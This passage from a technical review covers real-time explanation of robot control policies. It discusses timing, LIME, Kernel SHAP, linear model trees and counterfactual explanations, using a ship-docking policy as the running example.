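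Some cars do not even leave the driver enough time to take over. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles signaled the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane, which was too late for any form of explanation to help.

Splitting the warning into two stages might leave time for an explanation. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* compared intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds between the stages. Drivers took over significantly faster with 5 or 7 seconds than with 3 or 9. The 20-word explanation takes about five seconds to read, so a robot could perhaps give its reasons with the early warning and keep the final request to a tone or a single word. The slower takeovers at 9 seconds suggest that more notice isn't always better. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may take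 a very early request for a false alarm.

An operator watching a ship dock already has some idea of the situation, unlike a driver who has been reading email, and a slow ship usually leaves more time than a car on a motorway. But the drivers in these studies were clearly told to take over. The ship's operator has to decide whether to intervene at all, and takeover studies don't measure how long that decision takes.

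### Waiting for an answer

People's patience also limits how long an explanation may take. *Wait for It* (2026) reports that the gap between speakers in spoken English averages about 239 milliseconds, and that people find delays of more than two seconds unacceptable in many kinds of interaction. The 0.2 seconds of computation in the illustration would fit within that average gap.

People may prefer a talking robot to pause briefly before it answers. Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond*, found that users most preferred a delay of one second, and recommended that a robot respond within two. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that pauses of about four seconds can break a person's train of thought, though tolerance varies with the task, the person's expectations, and whether the system gives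 informative signs that it is working.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested longer delays in virtual reality. Its 54 participants talked with nine animated characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Afterwards, 31 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite. During some of the waits, the character made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Compared with silence, this made answers seem significantly quicker at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but did not significantly improve ratings of the character's competence or the participant's engagement. A loading symbol with a sound had no significant effect on any rating.

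These experiments measured whether people minded waiting, which does not reliably show whether an answer arrives in time to be useful. The owner of a household robot may be irritated by a harmless three-second delay, while an operator may need an answer in less than one second. Filler phrases could even be dangerous in an urgent situation, because they encourage the operator to wait for the rest of the answer. A short, accurate message such as "wall close" would fill the pause better.

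### Keeping the explainer from delaying the robot

A slow explainer can do more harm when it shares a processor with the controller, because it may delay the robot's actions as well as its own output. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed each action by up to 20 time steps in four simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Performance fell as the delay grew. In other tests, they imitated low throughput by making the agent repeat each action for several steps, and performance generally fell again. The four-legged body was affected less than the cart or the two-legged body, probably because it is more stable.

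The agents in these tests trained with the delays, so they could learn to compensate for them. A policy trained without delays may do worse if an explainer later shares its processor.

Suppose the policy of the robot in the worked illustration needs 0.01 seconds to compute each action. If a single program runs the policy and then the explainer, the explainer occupies the processor for 0.2 seconds and the robot misses its next four actions. The robot then has to repeat its last command or stop, so the operator receives an explanation of behaviour that the explainer has disturbed.

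A real-time operating system can prevent this by giving the controller priority. Whenever an action is due, the system interrupts the explainer, runs the policy for 0.01 seconds, and lets the explainer continue. The explainer gets 0.04 seconds of each control period, so its 0.2 seconds of work take 0.24 seconds to finish. No action is late, and the operator will hardly notice the difference. The method works less well if the policy takes up most of the control period. If each action took 0.045 seconds to compute, the explainer would get only 0.005 seconds per period and need about two seconds to finish.

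Running the explainer on a separate processor avoids most of this competition. After each action, the controller stores a timestamped copy of the state and action, then continues without waiting. The explainer processes the newest copy in parallel. It also needs its own copy of the policy, because a model-agnostic method may query the policy many times and would otherwise delay the queries that steer the robot. The two processors may still share memory, battery power and cooling, so developers have to test the robot with the explainer running at full load.

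The explainer must also skip actions when it falls behind. If the robot takes 20 actions a second and the explainer can explain only five, the queue of unexplained actions would grow by 15 every second. After ten seconds, the explainer would be starting on an action 7.5 seconds old.

Moving the explainer to a remote server would free the robot's own processor but add network delays. Maslych and colleagues describe this choice for their virtual characters. Speech and language models that run locally use resources that graphics and physics also need, while cloud models depend on a connection that may be congested or fail.

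Large robot policies now face a similar problem even without an explainer. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, worked with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their robots had to act 30 times a second, or once every 33 milliseconds, but the model took about 67 milliseconds to respond. In three of four tasks, the researchers added another 100 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a weaker computer. They estimate the delay in control steps as

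d = ⌊t × f⌋ + 1

where t is the computing time in seconds, f is the number of actions per second, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 67 milliseconds, this gives three steps. The model has to start computing at least that many steps before the robot needs the result.

In their solution, the large model proposes a block of future movements while the robot is still carrying out the previous block. Just before the new movements begin, a much smaller network adjusts them to the latest camera images, and a third network picks the most promising version. Across four tasks, including balancing a ball on a plate and picking up a block from a turntable, the robots succeeded in an average of 29 of 30 attempts. A comparison method that also planned while the robot was moving but made no late adjustments averaged 25, and one that could pause between blocks averaged 18.8.

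Explainers could divide the work in the same way. A slow process would work out the reasons in the background, and a quick check would discard any explanation that no longer fits the latest state. Dong and colleagues did not test this. Their method also makes movements harder to explain, because each one depends partly on images the large model received several steps earlier and partly on the newest ones. An explainer that used only the newest images could miss why the robot began the movement.

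## Feature attributions from sampling methods and linear model trees

LIME and Kernel SHAP, two of the best-known ways to compute feature attributions, run the policy on many altered versions of the current state for each explanation. With a linear model tree, most of the computation happens before the robot starts, so each explanation during operation takes only a short calculation.

### How LIME produces an attribution

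Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the fact that many complicated functions look almost straight close to a single point. They described it for text and images, where the altered versions leave out words or grey out patches. For the docking ship, the natural equivalent is to change the nine numbers in the state. Suppose the operator wants to know why the bow thruster is pushing to port with 20 kilonewtons. LIME would then proceed as follows:

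1. It makes N copies of the current state x and changes the numbers in each copy at random.
2. It runs the policy on every copy z and records the bow thruster's force, f(z).
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with the copy's distance D from the real state: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. It selects a few inputs that predict the recorded forces well, and fits a linear function g of those inputs that makes the weighted error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible.

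The coefficients of g are the explanation. If the coefficient for the distance to the wall is −2.5, each metre closer to the wall adds about 2.5 kilonewtons to the push, as long as the ship stays near its current state.

The time an explanation takes depends on N and on how long the policy takes to run. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in a timing test, which for the ship would mean running the policy 5,000 times per explanation. The five thruster outputs can share these runs, because every run produces all five. On a laptop, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest, a model that combined 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, an image-recognition network. Hardware is much faster now, but networks are also much larger.

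Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same state can give different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, since distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that the sampling introduces uncertainty that people should not overlook. On an operator's display, the attributions could keep changing while the ship lay still. Using more copies reduces the noise but takes longer.

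The designer also has to choose σ, which sets how quickly the weights shrink. A large σ makes the straight line average over regions where the policy behaves differently, while a small σ leaves few copies with enough weight to affect the fit.

### How Kernel SHAP produces an attribution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount the member adds to the earnings by joining, averaged over all orders in which the group could form. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the policy's output for the current state and its average output.

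An invented policy has only two inputs, the distance to the wall and the heading error, and on average it pushes the bow to port with 4 kilonewtons. Knowing only the distance raises the expected push to 14 kilonewtons, knowing only the heading error raises it to 8, and knowing both gives the actual push of 20. The distance adds 10 if it is learned first and 12 if it is learned second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. The heading error adds 4 or 6, so its value is 5. The two values add up to 16 kilonewtons, the difference between the actual push and the average push.

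Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. With its usual weights, LIME violates the first condition, the third, or both.

Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by regression:

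1. It chooses subsets of the inputs.
2. For each subset, it keeps the chosen inputs at their current values, fills in the others from stored states, runs the policy on the results and averages the outputs.
3. It gives each subset a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where M is the number of inputs, s is the number kept, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M.
4. It fits a linear function with one variable per input, equal to 1 if the subset keeps that input and 0 if it does not. The coefficients are the attributions.

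With nine inputs, a subset that keeps one input or eight has a weight of 1/9, while a subset that keeps four or five has a weight of 1/315. Subsets near either extreme get the most weight because they show what one input does almost alone, or what its absence does to an almost complete state. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty subset and the full one, so the program treats those two as fixed constraints that make the attributions add up exactly.

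Nine inputs have 512 subsets. If the program stores 100 states for filling in missing values, the 510 subsets that are neither empty nor full require 51,000 runs of the policy. The full subset needs one more run, and the program can compute the average for the empty subset once and reuse it. An explanation therefore takes about ten times as many runs as LIME with 5,000 copies, but the result does not vary randomly as long as the stored states stay the same.

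The number of subsets doubles with every added input. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the program has to estimate the answer from a sample of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have since worked out how large the resulting errors are and developed an unbiased version of the estimate.

### What thousands of policy runs cost

This may be practical for a policy as small as the docking network. One run takes about 166,000 multiplications, so 51,000 runs take about 8.5 billion. A processor that managed 50 billion a second would finish in 0.17 seconds if the software ran the states in large batches. This would be quick enough for an operator, who needs several seconds to read the explanation. Running the states one at a time would take much longer, because starting each run takes extra time.

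Policies that use camera images are far slower. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 5 milliseconds per run on a fast graphics processor for a robot that acts ten times a second, so 5,000 runs in sequence would take 25 seconds and 51,000 would take more than four minutes. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports averages of 28 and 38 milliseconds for two tasks, so 5,000 runs would take more than two and three minutes, respectively. Running the policy in batches would shorten these times, but the explainer could not safely share the controller's processor because delays can impair control. When *Emergent Dexterity* raised the policy's computing time to 60 milliseconds, the robot moved jerkily and performed much worse.

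Slow computation matters less to a developer. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) computes SHAP values at every time step for a policy that controls an industrial compressed-air system. It uses artificial sweeps of pressure and demand to show how each input's importance changes over a control sequence. Nobody has to act on the results while the system runs, so the computation can take as long as necessary.

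### States that cannot occur

LIME and Kernel SHAP both change some inputs while leaving others alone, which can produce impossible states. For example, the berth lies beside the quay, so a ship one metre from the berth cannot be 100 metres from the nearest obstacle, but an altered state can combine these two values. The contact flag causes a more serious problem. Contact ended the attempt during training, so the network was never trained to choose an action with the flag on, and its outputs for such states are arbitrary. If LIME changed the flag at random, it would fit its linear function partly to these arbitrary outputs.

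Gjærum and colleagues point out in the first docking paper that SHAP assumes independent inputs, which robots often don't have, and that unrealistic samples lead to explanations that misrepresent the policy. They also cite research showing that a model's maker can exploit this weakness by building a model that behaves well on the artificial samples and badly on real inputs, so that the explanation hides a bias.

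In theory, SHAP avoids impossible states, because in Lundberg and Lee's definition it averages only over values of the missing inputs that are compatible with the known ones. But to make the calculation practical, they assume that the inputs are independent. Dropping that assumption is difficult, because few stored states will closely match the ship's current wall distance, heading and speed all at once.

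It also changes the meaning of the result. Suppose the network ignored the distance to the nearest obstacle and used only the distance to the berth. The two distances are related near the quay, so the distance to the obstacle would still help to predict the action, and the realistic average would attribute some of the action to it. This would mislead an operator who wanted to know what the ship was responding to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on the chosen rule for missing inputs. A developer has to decide whether an explanation should describe how the network calculates its actions, including in impossible states, or how much each input helps to predict those actions in real ones.

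*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers both kinds of average for policies with continuous actions. Its method computes the attributions during training and uses them to guide learning rather than to inform an operator.

### Integrated gradients and learned attributions

Integrated gradients avoids random sampling by using the network's derivatives. It draws a straight line from a baseline state b to the current state x and measures how sensitive the output is to each input at points along the line. The attribution of input i is

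(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

With 50 points, an explanation takes 50 runs of the network and 50 derivative calculations for each output, which is far less work than Kernel SHAP. However, the developer needs access to the network's internals and has to choose a baseline that carries no information. A black picture may work as the baseline for an image, but the ship has no obvious equivalent. A state of nine zeros would describe a ship at rest at its berth, with an obstacle at zero distance but the contact flag off, which is a contradiction. The line from this baseline to the current state may also pass through other impossible states.

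Another option is to train a network to predict the attributions, as FastSVERL does in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025). Its main form uses two networks. The first learns to predict the policy's average behaviour when only some inputs are known, using states the policy visits. The second learns to predict the Shapley values by minimising the same kind of weighted error as Kernel SHAP's regression, but over all visited states together instead of one at a time. A final correction spreads any remaining difference evenly over the inputs so that the values add up. After training, one run of the second network gives all the attributions for an action.

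Beechey and Şimşek tested accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. They then tried versions with 24 to 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training took between 1.1 and 1.3 million updates for the first network and between 0.7 and 0.8 million for the second, with no clear increase as the game grew. Because they could not calculate exact values for these versions, the second network's low final error shows only that its output closely matches that of the first, which may itself be wrong. In a variant, they replaced the first network with single random samples, which halved the training time and removed this source of error.

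FastSVERL can also update its explanations while the policy is still being trained. When the explanation networks received 10 or 50 updates for every update of the policy, their errors stayed fairly low. With only one or two updates, the errors rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly.

Beechey and Şimşek did not test FastSVERL on a robot like the ship, whose thrusters take continuous commands. Their tests used discrete actions, such as guesses in a game. They expect the method to adapt easily to continuous actions, but they consider continuous states a challenge because stored experience covers only scattered points. They also did not test whether the attributions help people.

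### Why the docking researchers turned to trees

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applied Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees to the docking policy and discussed how well each method suited it. LIME and Kernel SHAP build a new local model for every explanation, and *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) cites this comparison for the conclusion that such methods are often too slow for real-time use.

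Batching samples on a good processor might make either sampling method fast enough for a network of this size. Linear model trees also suit a robot with deadlines because the time to reach a leaf has a known upper limit, so developers can plan for the slowest case.

### Building a linear model tree

A decision tree puts each state through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest wall is more than 20 metres away, until the state reaches an endpoint called a leaf. A linear model tree has a linear function in each leaf, instead of the single fixed prediction used in an ordinary regression tree.

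In an invented example, the policy leaves the bow thruster idle when the wall is more than 20 metres away. Within that distance, it pushes the bow away from the wall with an extra 2.5 kilonewtons for every metre closer. A single straight line fits this behaviour badly, but a tree that splits the states at 20 metres can fit each group exactly with its own line. The force in kilonewtons is 0 in the leaf for longer distances and 50 − 2.5d in the leaf for shorter ones, where d is the distance in metres, so at 12 metres the force is 20 kilonewtons.

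Developers first have to collect examples of what the policy does. For the first docking tree, Gjærum and colleagues drew random states from the whole range of inputs and recorded the policy's actions. They built a tree from these examples, let it steer the simulated ship, and collected more examples from the attempts that failed. They repeated the process ten times and kept the tree from the ninth round because it did best on separate data. Getting a balanced set of examples was the most important and hardest part of the work, because the regions where the policy is least linear need the most examples.

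The program grows the tree one test at a time. For each leaf, it tries splitting on each input at evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest values in the data. For each candidate split, it fits a linear function to each side by least squares and adds up the errors. It keeps the best candidate if both sides have enough examples and the total error falls. It then splits the most promising leaf, and repeats until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. Because the limit is on leaves rather than depth, the tree can grow deep near the berth, where the manoeuvres are complex, and stay shallow for open water.

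This procedure is greedy, meaning it always takes the best immediate step. Finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. But a greedy search can miss a very good split that becomes available only after a poor one. Gjærum and colleagues therefore added small random changes to the thresholds and the choice of the next leaf, so that repeated runs produce different trees and developers can keep the best.

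### Running the tree beside the policy

The best tree in the second docking paper has 312 leaves, and a state reaches its leaf after at most 12 tests. Each leaf has one linear function for each of the five outputs. These functions use eight inputs, because the researchers left out the contact flag, so evaluating all five takes 40 multiplications. Turning the results into attributions takes perhaps another hundred simple operations. The total is about a thousandth of the arithmetic in one run of the docking network, and the explanation needs no extra runs of the network.

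The tree is fast to use but takes time to build. In the second docking paper, Gjærum and colleagues report that the greedy method took 75 seconds to build a tree with ten leaves and 171 seconds to build one with 50, not counting the rounds of data collection. If developers retrain the policy, they have to collect new examples and build the tree again, so a tree suits a finished policy better than a robot that continues to learn while it works.

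### From a leaf to an attribution

For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the function in a leaf is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

Gjærum and colleagues define the attribution of input i as its term's share of the summed absolute values of all the terms:

Iᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

A term with a positive share raised the output, and a term with a negative share lowered it. For example, if y = 2a − 0.5b + 1 with a = 3 and b = 4, the terms are 6 and −2, and the output is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. The constant gets no share. The absolute values of the two terms add up to 8, so the share of a is 6/8 = 0.75 and the share of b is −2/8 = −0.25.

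SHAP would give different attributions for the same function because it compares each input with its average, while the tree's formula compares it with zero. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear function with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If a averages 2 and b averages 6, the values are 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and −0.5 × (4 − 6) = 1. The attribution of b is now positive because b is below its average, so it lowers the output less than usual.

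Comparing inputs with zero can be misleading. In the invented leaf for the ship, 50 − 2.5d, the only term at 12 metres is −30, so the distance to the wall gets a share of −1. An operator would conclude that the wall reduced the push to port, when it was the reason for the push. This happens because the push comes from the constant, which gets no share. If the developer measured the distance from 20 metres, where the thruster becomes idle, the contribution would be −2.5 × (12 − 20) = 20 kilonewtons, which is the whole push. A sensible reference value for each input would prevent this error. The display that Gjærum and colleagues propose for seafarers uses absolute values, so it would at least hide the wrong sign.

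An input whose value is zero also gets no share, however large its coefficient. If a ship's heading were exactly right, heading would get no credit, even if the policy would correct the slightest deviation.

### How closely the trees match the policy

Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, states that the validity of the explanations depends on how similar the tree is to the policy. The first docking tree had 681 leaves. Gjærum and colleagues compared its outputs with the network's over 1,000 attempts from random starting points. They stopped each attempt at step 800 because a docked ship repeats the same states, which the tree imitates well, and including more of them would have made the average look better.

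The mean absolute errors were between 7.6 and 9.3 per cent of each output's range. For the force of one stern thruster, the mean error was 15.84 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 25.6, so some errors were much larger than the average. The largest errors usually came at the start of an attempt, when the ship was far from the harbour and a wrong command did little harm.

When the tree steered the ship itself, it failed about 3 per cent more often than the network. In most attempts where only the tree failed, the two followed similar paths until near the end, and Gjærum and colleagues conclude that the explanations remain useful in such cases. The paths differed most when the network failed. The researchers suggest possible causes, including too few examples from these situations, a tree that is too shallow there, and a policy that never found a proper strategy.

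This unreliability matters because the operator most needs an explanation when the policy is about to fail. Gjærum and colleagues propose alerting the person in charge when the tree's prediction differs greatly from the network's action. Both are available in every control period, so comparing them takes almost no computation. A display could also withhold the attributions when the difference is too large for them to be credible.

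### Ordered splitting and joint outputs

In the second docking paper, the researchers restricted which inputs the tree could test at each stage. The program first searches for splits on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth. When these no longer help, it tries the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and finally the ship's speeds and rate of turn. The researchers chose this order to resemble the logic of a ship's guidance system.

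Ordering cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds and improved accuracy even more than speed. It also made the repeated rounds of data collection unnecessary. The researchers could instead use runs by the network from 1,000 starting points, 800 of them for building the trees, which kept impossible states out of the data.

| Tree | Leaves | Depth of leaves | Mean absolute error, as a share of each output's range |
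|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, greedy | 681 | 5 to 15 | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| Second paper, greedy | 467 | 3 to 16 | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Second paper, ordered | 100 | 3 to 11 | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Second paper, ordered | 312 | 3 to 12 | 1.3% to 2.1% |

The fairest comparison is within the second paper, where the ordered tree with 100 leaves was more accurate than the greedy tree with 467. Restricting the search based on knowledge of the task can help because a greedy search with more options has more chances to choose a split that looks good immediately but doesn't help later. Gjærum and colleagues chose the order by hand and recommend testing several alternatives, so developers of another robot would have to find their own order.

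Each of the four trees predicts all five thruster outputs together. Each leaf has five linear functions, and the program chooses splits by the functions' average error after scaling the outputs to a common range. The researchers initially justified this on practical grounds, because building five trees takes much longer than building one. In their 2023 comparison of tree-building methods, part of Gjærum's thesis, they found that predicting the outputs together also matters for accuracy, because separate trees can miss how coupled actions depend on each other.

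None of the trees is simple enough for a person to understand as a whole, though people can still follow a single path through one. In the 2020 master's thesis *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, deeper trees imitated the agent's policy better but became less transparent in proportion to their depth. The docking researchers chose their most accurate tree, since all of their trees were too large to grasp anyway.

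### Whether the attributions are right

The attribution comes from the tree's coefficients, which may be wrong even where the tree predicts the action accurately. A developer with access to the network could check them against the network's derivatives at the same state.

Gjærum and colleagues checked the attributions in a simulated docking. After the ship reached the berth, the tree's largest attributions were for the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. These two inputs and the rate of turn were changing most, while the distances to the berth were almost constant. Since only inputs that change can make the output change, the researchers concluded that the attributions were correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a docked ship's distances to the berth are close to zero, and the formula would therefore give them very small attributions even if the policy depended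 heavily on them.

In the path-following thesis, the tree's attributions appeared comparable to SHAP's. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two methods differ, but SHAP's values may themselves depend on states that cannot occur.

### What the attributions leave out

The formula uses only the function in the leaf, not the tests that led there. In the invented example, the leaf for walls more than 20 metres away has a constant output of zero. If the operator asks why the bow thruster is idle, the formula gives no attribution because there is nothing to divide up. The correct answer, that the wall is far enough away, is in the test. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that the path to the leaf matters, but warn against simply adding it to the explanation, because even a tree that nobody can reduce further may contain irrelevant tests.

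Attributions can also jump when the ship crosses from one region to another, because the program fits each leaf separately and neighbouring functions may not agree at the border. In one simulated docking, the ship's position and heading relative to the berth accounted for most of the attribution for about the first 250 steps. From then until about step 750, the attributions changed rapidly with no clear pattern. The network's output varies continuously with its inputs, so at least some of these jumps probably came from the tree. An operator could not tell whether the policy was responding to something new or the ship had crossed a border. Averaging the attributions over a second or two would steady the display, but real changes would also take longer to appear.

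The attributions treat each output separately, although the thruster commands depend on one another. To check the tree's fidelity, Gjærum and colleagues calculated the combined effect of all three thrusters (a forward force, a sideways force and a turning moment). The tree and the network behaved very similarly by this measure. Using these three quantities as the tree's outputs would let developers explain directly why the ship is turning, but the docking papers did not try this.

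In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) studied a related tree that imitates an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Removing branches after the tree had grown brought its estimates closer to the agent's, while limiting growth in advance had mixed or negligible effects on performance.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review from October 2026, still cites the docking group's linear model trees as a method for robots with several continuous outputs. It focuses on using the trees for counterfactual explanations, which the same regions and linear functions can also provide.

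## Finding counterfactual explanations while the robot runs

Feature attributions can show the operator of the docking ship that the wall accounts for most of a push to port, but not how far away the wall would have to be for the push to stop. A counterfactual explanation gives that distance. Developers can use the regions and linear functions of a linear model tree to find counterfactuals quickly, if they define what counts as a different action and exclude impossible states from the search.

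### How different is different enough

A policy that can only brake or not brake changes its decision at a definite boundary, so there is no need to choose how large a change in action to look for. If a robot brakes for any obstacle within 2 metres and the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, the counterfactual is the same scene with the obstacle just over half a metre further away.

The ship's bow thruster has no such boundary. In the invented leaf where the force is 50 − 2.5d kilonewtons, moving the wall from 12 metres to 12.01 lowers the force from 20 kilonewtons to 19.975, which is too small a change to be useful to an operator. How large a change matters depends on the situation. Half a kilonewton may matter when the hull is almost touching the quay but not 300 metres out.

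Gjærum and colleagues define a continuous counterfactual as a state as close as possible to the current one in which the robot's action would be as different as possible. These aims usually conflict, because a larger change in the action tends to need a larger change in the state. Someone still has to decide how much change in the action justifies a given change in the state, but does so by setting weights in a formula instead of a threshold.

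Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, let the user set the threshold directly. The user gives a range B of acceptable actions, and the program looks for a state x′ that satisfies

f(x′) ∈ B and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

where f is the policy, x is the current state and ε is a small distance. For the ship, an operator who asks why the bow thruster isn't idle might accept any force below 2 kilonewtons as idle. A range like this has a plain meaning, but an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre has no time to type one in. Designers would have to prepare ranges for the likely questions beforehand.

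### Searching the tree leaf by leaf

Gjærum and colleagues tested their method on the docking policy and on a network trained to balance an inverted pendulum. In both cases, a linear model tree imitates the network. For a current state x and action y, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the leaf that contains x and ranks the tree's leaves by how many tests separate them from it.
2. It takes the closest leaf and searches inside it for the state x′ that minimises an objective. The borders of the leaf and any known limits on inputs and outputs serve as constraints, and the leaf's linear function predicts the action y′ for each candidate.
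3. It runs the network on the chosen x′ and records the action the network actually gives.
4. It reports how the two states differ and how the two actions differ. If the user wants more explanations, it repeats the search in the next leaf.

Each search is fairly small because it covers one region, where each output is a single linear function. A direct search of the network would have to handle a function that changes slope wherever one of its 800 hidden units switches on or off.

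The third step makes these explanations more reliable than the tree's attributions. If the tree predicts a force of 4 kilonewtons at x′ and the network gives 3, the operator sees 3. An inaccurate tree can lead the search to a poor choice of x′, but the operator still sees what the network would do there. Gjærum and colleagues add that the search might have found a better counterfactual with a different objective.

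The ranking relies on the assumption that the tree places similar regions near each other. This can fail at tests near the root. If the first test is whether the wall is more than 20 metres away, states at 19.9 and 20.1 metres lie in different halves of the tree. The program would rank every leaf in the current state's half before any leaf in the other half, although the state it needs may be only 20 centimetres away.

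Searching every leaf and keeping the best result can avoid this problem. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, cited by Gjærum and colleagues, do this for trees whose tests each use a single input, which guarantees finding the best counterfactual the tree contains. Their work does not cover several continuous outputs. Searching all 312 leaves of the docking tree would also require solving 312 optimisation problems for each explanation.

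### What the objective rewards

The objective turns the definition into a number that the program can minimise. In the form that matches the researchers' stated aims, it is

z = |x − x′| − (y − y′)² + s(x′)

The term |x − x′| is the distance between the two states, so this term favours counterfactuals close to the current situation. The term (y − y′)² is the squared difference between the two actions, and its minus sign makes the program look for a large change in action. The last term, s(x′), counts how many inputs have changed. It favours explanations that change one input a lot over those that change many inputs slightly, because people find a single change easier to follow.

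A user may instead ask for a particular action Y, as in "Why 20 kilonewtons and not zero?" The program then has to bring y′ close to Y, so the squared term changes sign:

z = |x − x′| + (Y − y′)² + s(x′) + s(y′)

The extra term s(y′) counts the changed outputs, which keeps a counterfactual about the bow thruster from changing the two stern thrusters unnecessarily.

These terms have different units, so the result depends on how the developer scales them. Suppose a general search tests moving the wall 8 metres further away, which would remove the 20-kilonewton push. In metres and kilonewtons, the change in the state adds 8 to the objective and the change in the action subtracts 400, so the program accepts the move. If the developer measures force in units of 100 kilonewtons, the same change in the action subtracts only 0.04, and the program rejects the move. Gjærum and colleagues call tuning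 this formula crucial.

The signs in both of the preprint's formulas contradict these aims. Its general objective subtracts s(x′), so a program that minimised it would prefer to change many inputs. Its objective for a requested action subtracts the squared distance from the request and both counts. If an operator asked why the thruster wasn't idle, a program minimising this formula would favour the action furthest from idle. In the invented leaf, it would return a ship with its hull against the wall and the thruster at the full 50 kilonewtons. Maximising the formulas would not help, because the first term would then favour distant states.

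The printed constraints are also wrong. They require each input to be above its upper limit and below its lower limit, which is impossible, so the researchers' own program must have differed from the text at least there. The printed ranking procedure has an error too. It stops before it reaches the root, so it misses every leaf on the other side of the first test, even when the tree has only two leaves.

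The preprint has only one version, from December 2022, and no correction is listed. Gjærum's thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, lists the paper as accepted by the 2023 World Congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Developers using the formulas should check them against both the conference version and the stated aims.

### A one-input example

An invented tree has one input, x, one output, y, and two leaves. The action is y = 2x for x up to 1 and y = 5 − x for x from 1 to 3. The current state is x = 0.8, so the action is 1.6. The program searches the neighbouring leaf with the corrected general objective, in which s(x′) equals 1 because the only input changes.

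| Candidate state x′ | Predicted action y′ | Change in state | Squared change in action | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | About 4 | 0.2 | 5.76 | −4.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.16 | 3.04 |

The lowest value is just above 1, where a small change in the state gives the largest change in the action. The explanation would be that if x had been slightly more than 1 instead of 0.8, the action would have been about 4 instead of 1.6.

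The tree predicts a jump from 2 to 4 at the border, which the network cannot make because its output varies continuously. Suppose the network's output rises steadily from 1.8 at x = 0.9 to 3.9 at x = 1.1. If the program chooses x′ = 1.01, the network outputs about 3, which the explanation reports correctly. But increasing x by another 0.09, to 1.1, would have changed the action much more. The program did not find that state because the tree predicts that the action is already falling at 1.01.

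This problem is likely to recur. With one input, the general objective within a neighbouring leaf is always lowest at one of the leaf's edges, unless a limit on the output stops the search earlier. The tree's predictions may be poor at these edges. Developers could reduce the problem by running the network on a few states around x′ and keeping the best, which would take little extra time for a network as small as the docking policy.

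### Whether a quarter of a second is fast enough

Gjærum and colleagues timed their method on a laptop processor, an Intel Core i9-9980HK, and averaged the results over 250 states. An explanation took 0.21 seconds for the pendulum, whose tree has 220 leaves, and 0.036 seconds for the docking ship, whose tree has 312. They conclude that the method suits real-time use because it produces an explanation in less than a quarter of a second, faster than people can interpret it.

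This comparison is inconclusive because the operator's total time includes both computing and reading, so slow reading leaves less time for computing. But if an operator needs five seconds to read an explanation, 0.21 seconds of computing adds only about 4 per cent to that time, and 0.036 seconds adds less than 1 per cent.

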